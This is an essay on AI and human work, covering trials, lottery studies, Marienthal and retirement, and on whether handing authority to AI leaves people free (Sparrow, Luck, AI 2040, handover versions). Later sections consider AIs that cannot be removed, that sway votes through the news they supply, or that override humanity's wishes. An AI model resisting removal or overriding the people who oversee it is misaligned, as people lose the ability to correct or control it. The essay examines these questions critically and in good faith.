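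One reason people might still have jobs is comparative advantage. Suppose a robot can draft 100 contracts or give 10 haircuts in an hour, and a person can draft one contract or give one haircut. In the time it takes to give one haircut, the robot could draft 10 contracts, but the person could draft only one. As long as robots are scarce, it makes sense for the person to cut hair. But nobody will pay her more for a haircut than a robot's haircut costs. If an hour of the robot's time costs £1, she can earn at most 10p an hour, which isn't enough to live on. If she goes fishing instead, it makes little difference, because a robot can do her hour's work in six minutes.

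People may prefer a human singer or midwife, and may want a human judge because they think a person should exercise moral judgement. These preferences could survive any improvement in machines. But it can be hard to tell a preference for people from dissatisfaction with bad machines. Lazarus (2026) recalls in *The Big Drift* that the payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of about 700 customer service agents, then began rehiring people in 2025 to improve quality. A better assistant would remove that reason for hiring them.

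So the claim is probably too strong as a forecast. But most people would still have no needed work if the world needed only some singers, midwives and judges.

### People who could afford to work less

Several studies have followed people who suddenly had less need to earn. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial in two American states. Two non-profits gave 1,000 randomly chosen people $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had an average household income of about $29,900, which the larger payment raised by about 40%.

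The payments reduced the share of people in work by 3.9 percentage points and cut recipients' working time by one to two hours a week. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. They spent no more time on childcare, exercise or improving themselves, and the data were good enough to rule out even small increases. They became more interested in starting businesses but didn't start noticeably more of them. OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, a summary from the group behind the trial, reports no statistically significant effect on work among people over 30.

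These findings may disappoint anyone who hoped that free time would produce better-read citizens and more attentive parents. However, one of the trial's estimates, 1.4 hours a week, is only 12 minutes a day. Few people could learn a musical instrument in that time, and it is little evidence of what they would do with another 40 hours a week.

In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues used records of Swedish lottery players, mainly comparing people who had the same chance of a large prize but won different amounts. Winners' yearly earnings fell by about 1.1% of the prize and stayed lower for more than ten years. A prize of 1 million kronor (about $140,000) reduced earnings by about 11,000 kronor a year, or 5.5% of average earnings.

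That average is about 200,000 kronor, so a prize of 5 million is worth 25 years' pay. If the same rule holds for a prize that large, the winner will earn about 55,000 kronor less a year and keep almost three-quarters of their former earnings. Cesarini and colleagues found little sign that the rule changes with the size of the prize. Winners mostly worked fewer hours, and they were no more likely than others to change employer or occupation.

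Most people who can afford to work less evidently keep working. They may like their jobs or be cautious with money. Another reason is that everyone else is still at work, so a lottery winner who quits may have no company on weekdays. If AI freed a whole town from work at once, people might find it easier to stop.

Some people may work more for a while. Cowen, in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, says AI has made him much busier. He expects total leisure to increase in the long run, but thinks people alive now will have to cope with too much meaning in their lives rather than too little. That seems plausible for an economist whose work AI makes more valuable, but less so for a customer service agent whose work AI has replaced.

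### A village without a factory

Unlike lottery winners and trial participants, who could keep their jobs, the people of Marienthal, a village about 20 miles from Vienna, lost their work when the textile factory that almost all of them depended on closed in 1929. *Marienthal*, a book by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel first published in German in 1933, describes life in the village after the closure. Their team worked there from November 1931 to May 1932, according to the University of Graz's *The Marienthal Study*. By then, about three-quarters of the families were living on unemployment relief.

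Although the villagers had far more free time than before, they did less with it. Loans from the workers' library fell by 49% between 1929 and 1931, even though borrowing had become free. Membership of the Social Democratic Party fell by a third. The party's main newspaper lost 60% of its subscribers despite a special price for the unemployed, while a more entertaining paper that cost more lost only 27%. The cremation society grew because it saved families the cost of a funeral.

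The researchers asked 100 men to write down how they had spent each hour of a day. About half spent the morning idle or at the Workmen's Club, where they mostly played cards or chess, and slightly more did so in the afternoon. For one hour of his morning, one man wrote only that "in the meantime midday comes around". The researchers also timed people on the main street from behind a window. More than half of the men walked at 2 miles an hour, compared with 4 of the 17 women.

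Jahoda and colleagues estimated that 70% of families had become resigned, meaning that they kept their homes in order and cared for their children but had no plans or hopes. Another 23% were still making plans and looking for work, and 7% had broken down in despair or apathy. The true effect may have been a little milder, because about 60 people, mostly young and probably among the most energetic, had left to find work elsewhere.

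The villagers were very poor as well as out of work, so the loss of work may not explain their decline by itself. Relief came to about a quarter of normal wages. Children missed school because they had no shoes, and people ate cats. The families that were still making plans had about 34 schillings a month per adult, counting each child as a fraction of an adult, while those that had broken down had between 19 and 25. Poverty could explain much of the resignation, or resigned people could have been worse at finding odd jobs, which would have made them poorer.

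Comparing men and women helps to separate the effects of poverty from those of losing work. Husbands and wives shared the same poverty, but the wives still had necessary work. Three-quarters of the women spent their mornings on housework, and Jahoda and colleagues called them unpaid rather than unemployed. The women kept their sense of time, while husbands who had once been punctual came home late for lunch. This is quite good evidence that needed work protects people's sense of time and that poverty alone does not disrupt it.

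Yet housework was not enough for the women. Many had done it late at night after a full day in the factory, and they still wanted to go back there. One said she wanted to return "not only for the money", because she wasn't really alive when she was alone within four walls.

Jahoda later listed five things employment provides besides pay: a structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, a share in a collective purpose, status, and regular activity. The women of Marienthal had kept the daily structure and regular activity but lost most of the others. Lazarus extends the idea to whole societies, suggesting that work also stabilises politics by keeping many people occupied, though he presents this as a scenario rather than a finding.

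Jahoda's list doesn't show that only a job can supply these five benefits. In 2020 the regional employment service began offering a guaranteed job to every long-term unemployed person in the municipality that now includes Marienthal. The economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner found that participants gained on measures of all of Jahoda's main benefits, although their incomes rose too. A choir that rehearses every morning and performs for the whole county might offer much the same, but its members would have to take it seriously. Marienthal's theatre club kept going during the mass unemployment of the early 1930s, but its manager complained that the actors had lost their enthusiasm.

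The historian Clavey (2019) places the study within the debates of Austrian Marxists about the future of the working class. Many socialists had expected unemployment to make workers rebel, so the fall in party membership mattered a great deal to the researchers. This may have influenced which parts of village life they noticed, but it doesn't make their counts of library loans less reliable.

### Choosing to stop

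Retired people also live without paid work, but they usually have more money than unemployed people and more say over when they stop working. A simple comparison suggests that retirement harms them. In *The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life*, which used a survey of 8,113 older Americans, retired people scored 0.21 standard deviations lower on sense of purpose than working people, after adjustment for age. The scale included statements such as "My daily activities often seem trivial and unimportant to me".

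But illness or bereavement can both weaken someone's sense of purpose and lead them to retire. To separate the effect of retirement from these other causes, the researchers used the ages at which Americans can claim a public pension (62 for a reduced pension and 65 to 67 for a full one). Turning 62 doesn't itself cause illness or bereavement, so if people's sense of purpose rises sharply at that age, retirement is the likely cause.

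Retirement seems to have increased people's sense of purpose, though the size of the gain is very uncertain. The study's estimate, which uses both pension ages, is 0.32 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.57. The calculation can be illustrated with age 62 alone. Reaching 62 makes people about 17 percentage points more likely to be retired. If their average sense of purpose rises by 0.054 standard deviations at the same time, and the whole rise comes from the 17% who retired because they turned 62, those people gained about 0.32 standard deviations on average (0.054/0.17).

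The evidence is clearest for the first four years. For years four to eight, the estimate is smaller and the true effect could be zero. The result also applies only to people who retire because they can get a pension. Those who retired for this reason at 62 were 44% less likely than the whole sample to have been highly satisfied with their jobs, and 36% less likely to have a degree, so the group probably includes few people who love highly skilled work.

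Unlike the men of Marienthal, who had lost their work, these retirees had given up work that many of them disliked. They could also call themselves retired, which was respectable. Using German survey data, the economists Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb found in 2014 that long-term unemployed people became much more satisfied with their lives when they retired. Their days had hardly changed, but nobody expected them to look for a job any more.

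If much of the harm of unemployment comes from failing to do what others expect, AI could remove that harm by ending the expectation that people work. Marienthal is some evidence against this, because unemployment was normal there and most families were still resigned. But their resignation may also have come from frequent hunger and from remembering how much better life had been when the factory was open.

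The effects of money on well-being are mixed. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives, and this gain did not appear to fade over time, but the effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller. In the American cash trial, well-being rose in the first year and then returned to the comparison group's level. One possible reason for the difference is that the lottery winners could keep their money, while the trial participants knew their payments would end.

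All of this evidence comes from societies that still needed most adults to work. A retiree can feel that she has done her share, and a bored lottery winner can look for another job. Nobody has studied children who grow up knowing that no one will ever need their work. In Marienthal, the researchers held an essay competition in which teenagers and young adults wrote about their futures. The five apprentices who entered described specific plans in their trades, while the other ten entrants wrote about socialism or better times in general and hardly mentioned themselves. Fifteen essays are weak evidence, but they suggest that a child who never expects a career may respond differently from an adult who gives one up.

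### Earning respect without a job

In *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, Collier looks at groups that did not treat work as the centre of life. She argues that people can live meaningful lives without jobs but not without the respect of their peers. Work lets people earn respect for what they do. She expects that without it, respect will depend more on whom they know and which family or group they belong to.

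Courtiers at Versailles were rich and did little that other people would call work. One of them, the Duke of Saint-Simon, spent much of his life arguing about rank, including who could wear a particular hat in front of a duke. Collier admits that he was an extreme case. Her more modern example comes from the sociologist Susan Ostrander, who studied upper-class women in an American city in the 1980s. They sat on the boards of operas and hospitals and raised money for them. About a third disliked this but did it anyway, and one admitted that she got her satisfaction from the "illusion of being useful".

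These examples are better grounds for a modest worry about status than for a forecast. Court life grew out of centuries of hereditary privilege, as Collier points out, and the women of Ostrander's city lived among people who still had jobs. A society that no longer needed work might admire other achievements, such as playing the violin well. But admiration for skill tends to go to the best few, whereas a job lets an ordinary bus driver feel competent and useful every day.

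### Games as the ideal life

Some philosophers think a life without needed work could be better than any life people have now. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants the ball in the hole but agrees not to carry it there by hand, because that rule makes golf possible. Suits then imagined a utopia in which machines supply everything people want, including knowledge. He argued that games would then be the only activities worth doing, and concluded that they are the ideal of human life. Someone who loved carpentry could still build houses as a game, and a mathematician could look for her own proof of a theorem that AI had already proved.

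Suits himself raised a good objection. His main character, the Grasshopper, imagines the people of utopia deciding that their lives are not worth living if they are only games. The philosopher Thomas Hurka later helped explain why they might feel this way. He thinks that games are valuable because they are difficult, but that a difficult activity can also have a valuable result. A doctor who spends ten years finding a cure takes on a difficult task, as a chess player does, but the doctor's work also cures patients. On this view, a life of games could be the best one available in utopia but still be worse than a life that includes difficult work with valuable results.

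A chess player has agency in that she forms a plan and wins because of it. But her choices affect little outside the game, and if both players get bored, they can stop without hurting anyone.

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), John Danaher accepts this and largely welcomes it. He argues that paid work is bad for many people and getting worse, partly because it gives employers so much power over them. People could try to stay useful by merging with machines, but he prefers what he calls a virtual utopia, in which they pursue games, skills and friendships where the stakes are low. ("Virtual" doesn't have to mean wearing a headset.)

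Somebody or something would still have to decide what happens outside the games. Villagers could be very happy with their football league and still have no say over their water supply. Danaher could reply that most people already have almost no influence over global problems, so they would not be giving up much. That is true of one person acting alone, but people can also act together, and villagers who spent all their energy on football might forget how to run a campaign.

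### Purposes that depend on who does the task

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers a more extreme case, in which technology makes effort unnecessary even in people's free time. A pill could keep them fit without exercise, an AI system could choose their clothes better than they could, and a robot could read bedtime stories with endless patience. People would then lose the practical reasons that now help motivate many of their hobbies.

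Bostrom thinks people could still have pleasure, rich experiences and activities they enjoy for their own sake. They could set themselves artificial goals, as players do. They could also have purposes that come from their ties to other people and to traditions. Better technology doesn't threaten a goal that depends on a particular person. If a woman wants her brother to sing at her wedding, a machine with a better voice can't take his place.

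However, people could start inventing such wishes just to give each other something to do. If the brother learns that his sister only asked because he seemed depressed, he may feel like the fundraiser, who had only the illusion of being useful. Bostrom reasonably answers that many present purposes are equally arbitrary. A striker who scores in front of his home town doesn't feel that he has wasted the afternoon, even though nobody needed the goal. But the wish has to be sincere, and it is unclear how many sincere wishes of this sort there would be. They also tend to be small. A wedding song can matter enormously to two people without giving them any influence over the climate target or the liver formula.

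### Amodei on meaning and Teslo on cures

Amodei takes a similar view in the last part of his essay. He expects comparative advantage to keep people in work at first, because if AI does 90% of a job, the other 10% becomes more valuable. In the long run, he thinks AI will become so cheap and capable that this no longer applies, and society will need a different way to organise the economy. But he treats meaning as a separate question from income. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024), he says it is very likely a mistake to think a task is meaningless because an AI could do it better, since most people are not the best in the world at anything and this doesn't seem to bother them much.

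He is right that people can take pride in something without being the best at it. An amateur cyclist can be proud of getting up a mountain even though professionals do it in half the time. But a mediocre plumber's work matters partly because better plumbers are busy. He knows there are thousands of them, but none is available when a neighbour's kitchen floods at two in the morning. If millions of copies of a better plumber are always free, the mediocre plumber loses this reason to think his work matters, as well as his rank.

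Teslo (2026), in *Curing cancer won’t redeem AI*, objects to AI leaders answering public fears with promises of medical cures. Anthropic surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in 2026, and 64% worried about losing jobs to AI. Teslo, who has a background in biology and calls curing disease a noble mission, thinks these people fear losing agency, status and a role in society as well as their pay, and that a promise to cure cancer doesn't address those fears. She writes that cures would not be worth having if they came with a permanent loss of standing for most people.

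Her first point is sound. It restates the distinction between welfare and agency, since an extra 20 healthy years can't make a person needed. But her trade-off looks too severe, because illness and early death also take away agency. A man with lung fibrosis who can't climb the stairs has already lost a lot of it, and a cure would restore much of what he could do, while a person who dies at 40 has none left. The polls Teslo cites, in which Americans prefer new jobs to income support, also measure what people expect to want. The Americans who retired when their pensions came might have told a pollster a few years earlier that they would rather work.

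It is unclear why people would have to give up other decisions to benefit from new drugs found by AI. A system that finds drugs doesn't have to replace plumbers or councillors. If the same systems did all of these jobs, people would have delegated each one separately, and the benefits of the drugs would not justify delegating the other jobs.

### Children, care, worship and local politics

The phrase "leisure and social life" leaves out a lot of what people do without pay. A useful test for an unpaid activity is whether someone else would lose something important if a particular person stopped doing it.

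Raising a child clearly passes this test. A father who stops bringing up his daughter changes the rest of her life, which isn't true if he gives up golf. An AI tutor might teach her algebra better than he can, but he also helps shape what she will care about, and parents who left that to AI would be delegating a choice of aims. But parenthood can't fill a whole life. A couple with two children three years apart spend about 21 years raising them, which is roughly a third of their adult lives if they live to 80. If they lived to 150, as Amodei forecasts, it would be about a sixth.

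Care for sick or elderly people is a more mixed case. A robot might lift an old man out of the bath more safely than his son can, and the father might be less embarrassed, but he probably doesn't want the robot to replace his son's visits. Losing the practical tasks could even improve the visits. Collier recalls Adam Smith's view that friendship became freer once people no longer depended on friends and relatives to survive. But many people get to know their ageing parents through these tasks, and some would visit less if nothing needed doing.

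Worship fits the label of leisure worst, at least from a believer's point of view. A Muslim who prays five times a day is carrying out a duty that no one can delegate to a machine. Religious practice can also make a particular person necessary. Jewish communal prayer traditionally requires ten adults (ten men in Orthodox congregations), so if nine have arrived, the service depends on whoever comes next. The need for a tenth person is real to those waiting, even though it exists because the community maintains the rule.

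Local politics is partly social, but it also gives people some control over decisions such as whether a field becomes a playground or a car park. People with a good social life don't automatically organise politically. Collier describes the West End of Boston in the 1950s, where Italian American families spent most evenings together and had close friendships. They distrusted anyone who tried to lead and had no clubs or unions of their own. When the city decided to clear the neighbourhood, they repeatedly failed to organise against the demolition, and they lost their homes.

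Self-government is therefore the clearest exception to the claim. If residents decide how many houses to build and an AI system works out how to build them, the residents are doing something that matters and that the system can't do *for* them without taking it away. But they must be able to change the result. A council that approves every plan the system recommends, because its members have no basis for disagreeing, has become a social club that keeps minutes. (Whether people would be free under a wise AI that made such decisions for them is a separate question about political freedom.)

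Even real self-government could occupy only some people some of the time. Suppose a town of 30,000 adults has 20 councils and boards with 15 members each, and each member serves for one year. That makes 300 places, so each adult would serve about once a century. For each adult to serve one year in ten, the town would need 3,000 places and enough decisions to occupy the people in them. Ancient Athens came closer to this. It chose 500 council members by lot every year from perhaps 30,000 male citizens and let nobody serve more than twice, so a large share of them sat on the council at some point. Slaves and women, who could not vote, did much of the work that gave these citizens time for politics.

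## Whether rule by a benevolent AI would leave people free

Residents who ask an AI system how to build 500 houses can still vote for 200 instead. They would lose that power if they gave the system permanent authority to choose the number. Some people who work on AI think humanity should eventually make a similar choice globally. They call it handover, which means deliberately giving AI lasting authority over the direction of society.

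People sometimes confuse handover with successionism, the view that AI should succeed humans as rulers of Earth, even at the expense of human interests. The essayist Scott Alexander distinguished the two in *Against Against Handover* (October 2026), which Parekh (2026) summarises in *AI*. Supporters of handover put human interests first but think well-aligned AI in positions of control may serve those interests best. Alexander finds this plausible, and says almost everyone in AI safety rejects successionism.

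Teslo, the critic of promises to cure cancer, estimates that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of the view, and a larger share of people in core roles inside them. She had been in San Francisco for only a few weeks, so this is an impression rather than a survey. (Amodei has denied that he or Anthropic supports handover, though Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, is unconvinced.)

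### The state as a supplier

Handing government over to AI sounds less strange to someone who sees the state mainly as a supplier of services, such as issuing passports, settling disputes, insuring people against illness and keeping foreign armies out. Few people would mind if a machine renewed their passport in a minute instead of a clerk doing it in six weeks. If AI could also run the courts and the treasury better, someone who sees the state this way would have little reason to object.

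But a supermarket's customers can shop elsewhere, and the supermarket can't imprison them. The state also decides which services to provide and who pays for them. The comparison with a supplier works well for delegated operations such as renewing passports, but it leaves out most of what people argue about in decisions that involve choosing aims, such as who may become a citizen.

Alexander's five versions of handover are Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. The names suggest familiar kinds of government, which would leave people with very different powers.

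| Version | Government the name suggests | What people could still decide | Whether they could revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemalist AI | People govern, but an AI steps in if they break a founding rule, as Turkey's army did | Anything the founding rules allow | Only if the AI lets them change those rules |
| President Claude | An AI heads the executive under a constitution | Laws, budgets and who holds the office | Yes, if officials and soldiers obey the vote |
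| Parliament of Angels | Many benevolent AIs debate and pass laws | Perhaps whom each AI represents | Only if people can replace the members |
| Night Watchman | An AI prevents violence and leaves the rest alone | Almost everything | Probably not, since it would have to resist attack |
| God | An AI arranges the world as it sees fit | Whatever it leaves to them | No |

These answers are based on the names, and the details of a real arrangement could change them. Still, how much an AI does is a poor guide to how much control people keep, since the night watchman would do less than the president but could be much harder to remove.

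Alexander seems to prefer the fifth version. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes him as saying that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, they might as well prompt it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". If the AI is wiser than people and wants what is good for them, any limit on it can only make things worse.

Everything then depends on how sure people can be. Suppose a well-aligned AI would bring 90 units of benefit with limited powers and 100 with unlimited powers. If it is badly aligned, people can dismiss the limited one in time and end up with 0, while the unlimited one does 1,000 units of harm. With a probability *p* that the AI is well aligned, unlimited powers are better on average only if

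100*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*) > 90*p*

which requires *p* to be above 99%. The numbers are invented, but a small extra benefit can justify an irreversible step only when people are almost certain. Teslo asks how anyone could ever determine that an AI is benevolent, and Alexander's condition needs an answer to that.

### Handover in AI 2040

Teslo regards the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* as the most concrete account of handover. Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and four others wrote this long scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Companies publish all their AI research, dozens of them catch up with the leaders, and the world deliberately enters a state of "mutually assured compute destruction". The delay gives people years to work with AI of roughly human ability before anything stronger exists.

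In an online discussion of *AI 2040*, one of its writers said that by the epilogue "we should mostly be handing off to the AIs", which might be competent enough at philosophy to solve nearly all the remaining problems. The ending depends on this competence, but the same writer conceded that it may be very hard to achieve and may not arise by default, and wished the team had thought about it more carefully.

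In the epilogue, everyone receives a share of space, which one reader put at a ten-billionth of everything humanity could reach. Rules forbid slavery and torture, but owners can do nearly anything else they like, so the arrangement is close to the night watchman.

However, two short rules leave a lot to interpretation. According to the team's own plan for space, advanced AI might have to reflect for some time to work out exactly where the boundaries lie. Suppose a mother raises her children on a distant station, teaches them that all outsiders are wicked and owns the only ship. A reasonable judge could call this slavery, even though she has chained nobody. If an AI decides her case, it governs her, even if it never gives her another order.

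Readers raised the related problem that a believer might tell an AI assistant to keep him faithful to his religion for ever, and others might copy him to prove their devotion. One participant suggested forbidding permanent commitments unless people have some awareness of what they are giving up. Another possibility was a right to leave. Both are attractive, but an AI that enforced either would be choosing between the believer's freedom today and the freedom of his later self or his children.

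### Sparrow's argument about kind masters

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that people ruled by an AI would be unfree even if it were kind and stayed kind. He starts from a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that if people were lucky, intelligent computers might decide to keep them as pets.

Sparrow relies on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who defines freedom as the absence of domination. For Pettit, someone dominates you to the extent that they can interfere arbitrarily in choices you are in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the powerful party to respect your interests as you judge them, so it need not be random or foolish.

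A lodger whose landlady can evict her at any time is dominated, even if the landlady is fond of her and never does it. So the lodger laughs at the landlady's jokes and doesn't mention the damp. A tax office interferes with people far more, but it doesn't dominate them if they can challenge its demands in court and vote out the government that sets the rates.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's reasoning in numbered steps, which come to roughly this:

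1. People should want to be free.
2. To be free, they must not be under domination.
3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in their choices dominates them.
4. A superintelligence could do so, however friendly it was.
5. So people should not want even a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Steps 2 and 3 come from Pettit, and anyone who thinks freedom only means that nobody actually stops you will reject them. On that older view, the lodger is free until the landlady changes the locks. Sparrow thinks this view is so influential in our culture that writers worry about whether AI will be friendly and overlook the power it would have.

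The fourth step needs the most support. Sparrow accepts that a friendly AI can often serve as a tool, asking people what they want, listening to their debates and then carrying out their decisions. But he thinks power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason", which means that a government must justify itself in terms citizens accept and must lose its power if they remain unconvinced. Citizens can overthrow it as a last resort. Most writers on superintelligence assume that it could defeat any attempt to limit its power, so it could justify itself to citizens, but they could not remove it if they remained unconvinced.

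He adds Pettit's test of freedom, which is whether citizens can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. People living under a superintelligence would have a strong reason to please it, as dogs please whoever feeds them, and to consider how it might react before every large plan.

Sparrow allows that in some circumstances people should accept becoming an AI's pets, though the benefits would have to be spectacular. An end to most disease would be fairly spectacular, and a man dying of lung fibrosis might reasonably accept that trade. Sparrow identifies the freedom this man would lose, but his argument doesn't settle whether the benefits would justify losing it.

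Many people also have less freedom to lose than the argument assumes. Someone who lives under a cruel dictator is already dominated, and so is a worker whose boss can ruin him. If a kind AI replaced the dictator and the boss, these people would be no less free in Pettit's sense and would be much better off. Sparrow's warning applies most strongly to citizens of countries where people can still dismiss their rulers.

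### Neighbours, armies and copies

The 10,000 residents of a small town could ruin any one of their neighbours if they all decided to, and an army could seize power in almost any country. If being able to interfere with people is enough to dominate them, then perhaps nobody has ever been free, and a superintelligence would just be another source of domination.

A defender of Pettit can answer that the townspeople are not a single agent. They would have to agree to act together, some would refuse, and the police would arrest the rest. A general who wants to stage a coup needs thousands of soldiers to obey him, but an AI system that ran the police, the army and the power stations in millions of copies might not need anyone else's agreement. This seems a good answer, and it also explains why a parliament of AIs could be safer than one ruler.

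Suppose each AI has a 5% chance of turning against people. With a single ruler, the risk is 5%. With nine rulers, and five votes needed for any serious interference, the risk falls to about 1 in 30,000 if the AIs go wrong independently. If all nine are copies of one model with the same hidden flaw, the risk is still 5%. For real AIs from different companies, the risk would be somewhere in between.

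Even nine independent AIs could overrule people if five of them agreed. People would be safer than under one ruler, but they would still need some power of their own to be free in Pettit's sense.

### An AI that cannot want to interfere

Sparrow distinguishes an AI that will never want to harm people from one that is incapable of wanting to. The first still dominates people, just as a landlady dominates her lodger even if she happens to stay fond of the lodger for life. Sparrow accepts that the second could leave people free, but he has three doubts about it.

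One doubt is whether an AI with such limits on what it can want would count as an agent, and so as genuinely intelligent. Luck answers this well by pointing out that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks that makes them less of an agent. Another doubt is whether engineers could impose the limits on a mind much cleverer than their own. That is a technical question, and developers can't yet impose such limits reliably even on current models.

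Even if engineers succeeded in giving an AI fixed, benevolent motives, its idea of people's interests would also be fixed, while people's own idea may change. Suppose the designers understood human interests as health, safety and comfort, and a century later thousands of people want to settle a moon where a third of them will probably die young. The AI would not let them go, because it can't want to harm them and would still judge harm by the designers' idea of their interests.

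Designers could tie the AI to people's current wishes instead of a fixed list of interests, so that it could pursue only what people had authorised. But people disagree, so the AI would need a rule for whose wishes count, and whoever could change that rule would have a great deal of power over everyone else. For example, an AI that always obeyed one president would give that president a highly effective means of dominating everyone else.

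Some participants in the *AI 2040* discussion favour a more ambitious version called coherent extrapolated volition, in which the AI acts on what people would want after much longer reflection. After a thousand years of thought, the settlers might agree that going to the moon was a mistake. Pettit's definition, however, refers to people's interests as they themselves judge them. Luck quotes him as saying that replacing someone's interpretation of their interests with your own is a clear case of domination. One participant proposed a milder rule that would leave the settlers free to go. Under this rule, the AI warns people whenever they would certainly wish later that it had done so.

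People also have to be able to tell whether an AI cannot want to interfere with them or just has not wanted to yet. The two kinds of AI would behave identically for years. If nobody can distinguish them, people have reason to be equally careful around both, and they might be free without ever being able to rely on their freedom.

### Luck's comparison with God

Luck replies to Sparrow by putting God in place of the AI. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's definition of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. Such a being could interfere in anyone's choices, nobody could overthrow it, and people could hardly face it as equals. If Sparrow is right, people should therefore hope that God does not exist.

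Some people do hope that God does not exist. The writer Christopher Hitchens, for example, objected to God as a celestial dictator. But many believers, and some atheists who would be glad to be wrong, will find it absurd that people should hope for this. They then have to reject one of the argument's steps, and Luck rejects the first because he thinks people should not want to be completely free.

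Luck compares two futures. In both, humanity uses a friendly superintelligence to become immensely rich, grows decadent and fearful, and plans to attack every alien civilisation that might one day threaten its luxury. In the first, the AI cannot act against humanity's wishes, and humans destroy or subjugate all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against those wishes when that is right, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better, even though the AI in it dominates people.

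He concludes that people should want optimal rather than maximal freedom. The right kind of ruler would leave them as free as possible while keeping the ability to step in when that was right. He uses parents as an everyday example, citing the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that children would lose more than they gained if parents had no power to interfere arbitrarily in their lives.

The two futures do show that an unstoppable power could sometimes be worth having. In them, all of humanity has agreed on an atrocity, so a power that humanity could switch off would be useless. But someone who values Pettit's kind of freedom can welcome the AI's intervention without giving up step 1, because the attack would have put countless other beings under domination. The example also justifies only a power to prevent atrocities. It supports the night watchman much more than God, because it gives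 no reason to let the same AI set the planet's temperature or decide which patients get a liver.

The comparison with parents is weaker. Childhood ends, and a court can remove a child from parents who abuse their power. A permanent handover of power to AI would have neither safeguard. Luck explicitly declines to argue that humans are too immature to govern themselves. Without that claim, the example shows only that domination is sometimes acceptable, which Sparrow already allows.

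An AI would also differ in an important way from Swinburne's God, who is good by definition and was not trained by a company. The AI would be good only if its makers had succeeded, by a standard they had chosen themselves. Luck says he is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent. He claims only that if it were, the loss of freedom would not make it bad. On this reading, his view is closer to Sparrow's than it looks, since both think a kind AI would reduce freedom, though they disagree about whether people should mind.

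### A mandate that nobody can enforce

Handing authority to an AI might seem less alarming if people could take it back. Suppose a charter gives an AI authority over a country for ten years and lapses unless a majority of adults renews it. In the tenth year, 55% vote against renewal.

A president who loses an election leaves office partly because soldiers, clerks and banks would stop obeying him if he stayed. If voters decided to remove an AI that commands the drones, issues the permits and runs the payment system, only the AI could carry out their decision. Even if it did so promptly and in good faith, people would have depended on its willingness to go, which is what Sparrow means by living at another's sufferance. In the terms Aghion and Tirole used for bosses and subordinates, the voters would have formal authority and the AI would have real authority.

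The vote could also lose its value. If the AI supplies most of the news and answers most of voters' questions, it can influence the result without changing any ballots. And as with the aerosol programme, the country may have come to rely on the AI so heavily that stopping it suddenly would hurt more people than keeping it.

An unenforceable mandate still has some value. The AI can learn from it what people want, and an AI that takes promises seriously is more likely to leave if it has promised to. An end date also makes a breach unmistakable. Without one, people could argue for decades about whether the AI had stayed too long, whereas a missed deadline gives everyone, including other AI systems, a reason to act on the same day. These benefits reduce the chance of a bad outcome but don't give people control over the outcome.

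The AI might even return power without being asked. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* (2026) treats this as a serious possibility, for several reasons. AIs that took charge during an emergency might finish the job and stop. They might realise that they could no longer trust themselves with the abilities, or under the conditions, that the next stage required. They might also discover that their own values were wrong and be honest enough to step down. The post recommends maintaining human decision-making institutions in case this happens.

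One reader replied that institutions can formally survive after their members have lost the ability to use them. During a handover, people would mostly answer the AIs' questions and review their proposals. In the reader's view, people learn to judge difficult decisions by making them, and if the AI were successful, nothing would go wrong to reveal the loss. This seems right, although it is uncertain how fast such skills fade, since the studies of endoscopists conflict. A parliament that had only commented on budgets for thirty years might not know how to manage the treasury if it were handed back.

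### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

That parliament has a different problem from the lodger. Nobody is threatening it any more, but it can't do its job. In 2024, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguished domination from incapacitation and disenfranchisement. On an ordinary reading of the words, people are incapacitated when they can no longer act effectively, and disenfranchised when they lose their say in collective decisions.

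Disempowerment, disenfranchisement and domination do not always occur together. An AI can make a man more capable by curing his lung fibrosis and still be able to crush him. A superintelligence that only gives advice disenfranchises nobody, but it dominates everyone if it could take over whenever it liked. People who lose their vote to a weak government that they could overthrow within a week are disenfranchised but face little domination.

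The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, draws a similar distinction in *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026). He separates handing off trust from handing off decisions, and either can happen without the other. People hand off trust when AIs could do them serious harm and they rely on the AIs not to. They hand off decisions when AIs decide things without real human scrutiny.

A city that let a simple program set all its traffic lights and bus routes, without checking its decisions, would be delegating many decisions but placing little trust in the program, because it could still unplug it. A country that connected a superintelligence to its weapons and approved every order by hand would delegate few decisions, yet it would be trusting the system with far more and would be in much greater danger. Votes and appeals can remedy disenfranchisement, and practice can prevent incapacitation,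 but domination can end only if someone else holds the power.

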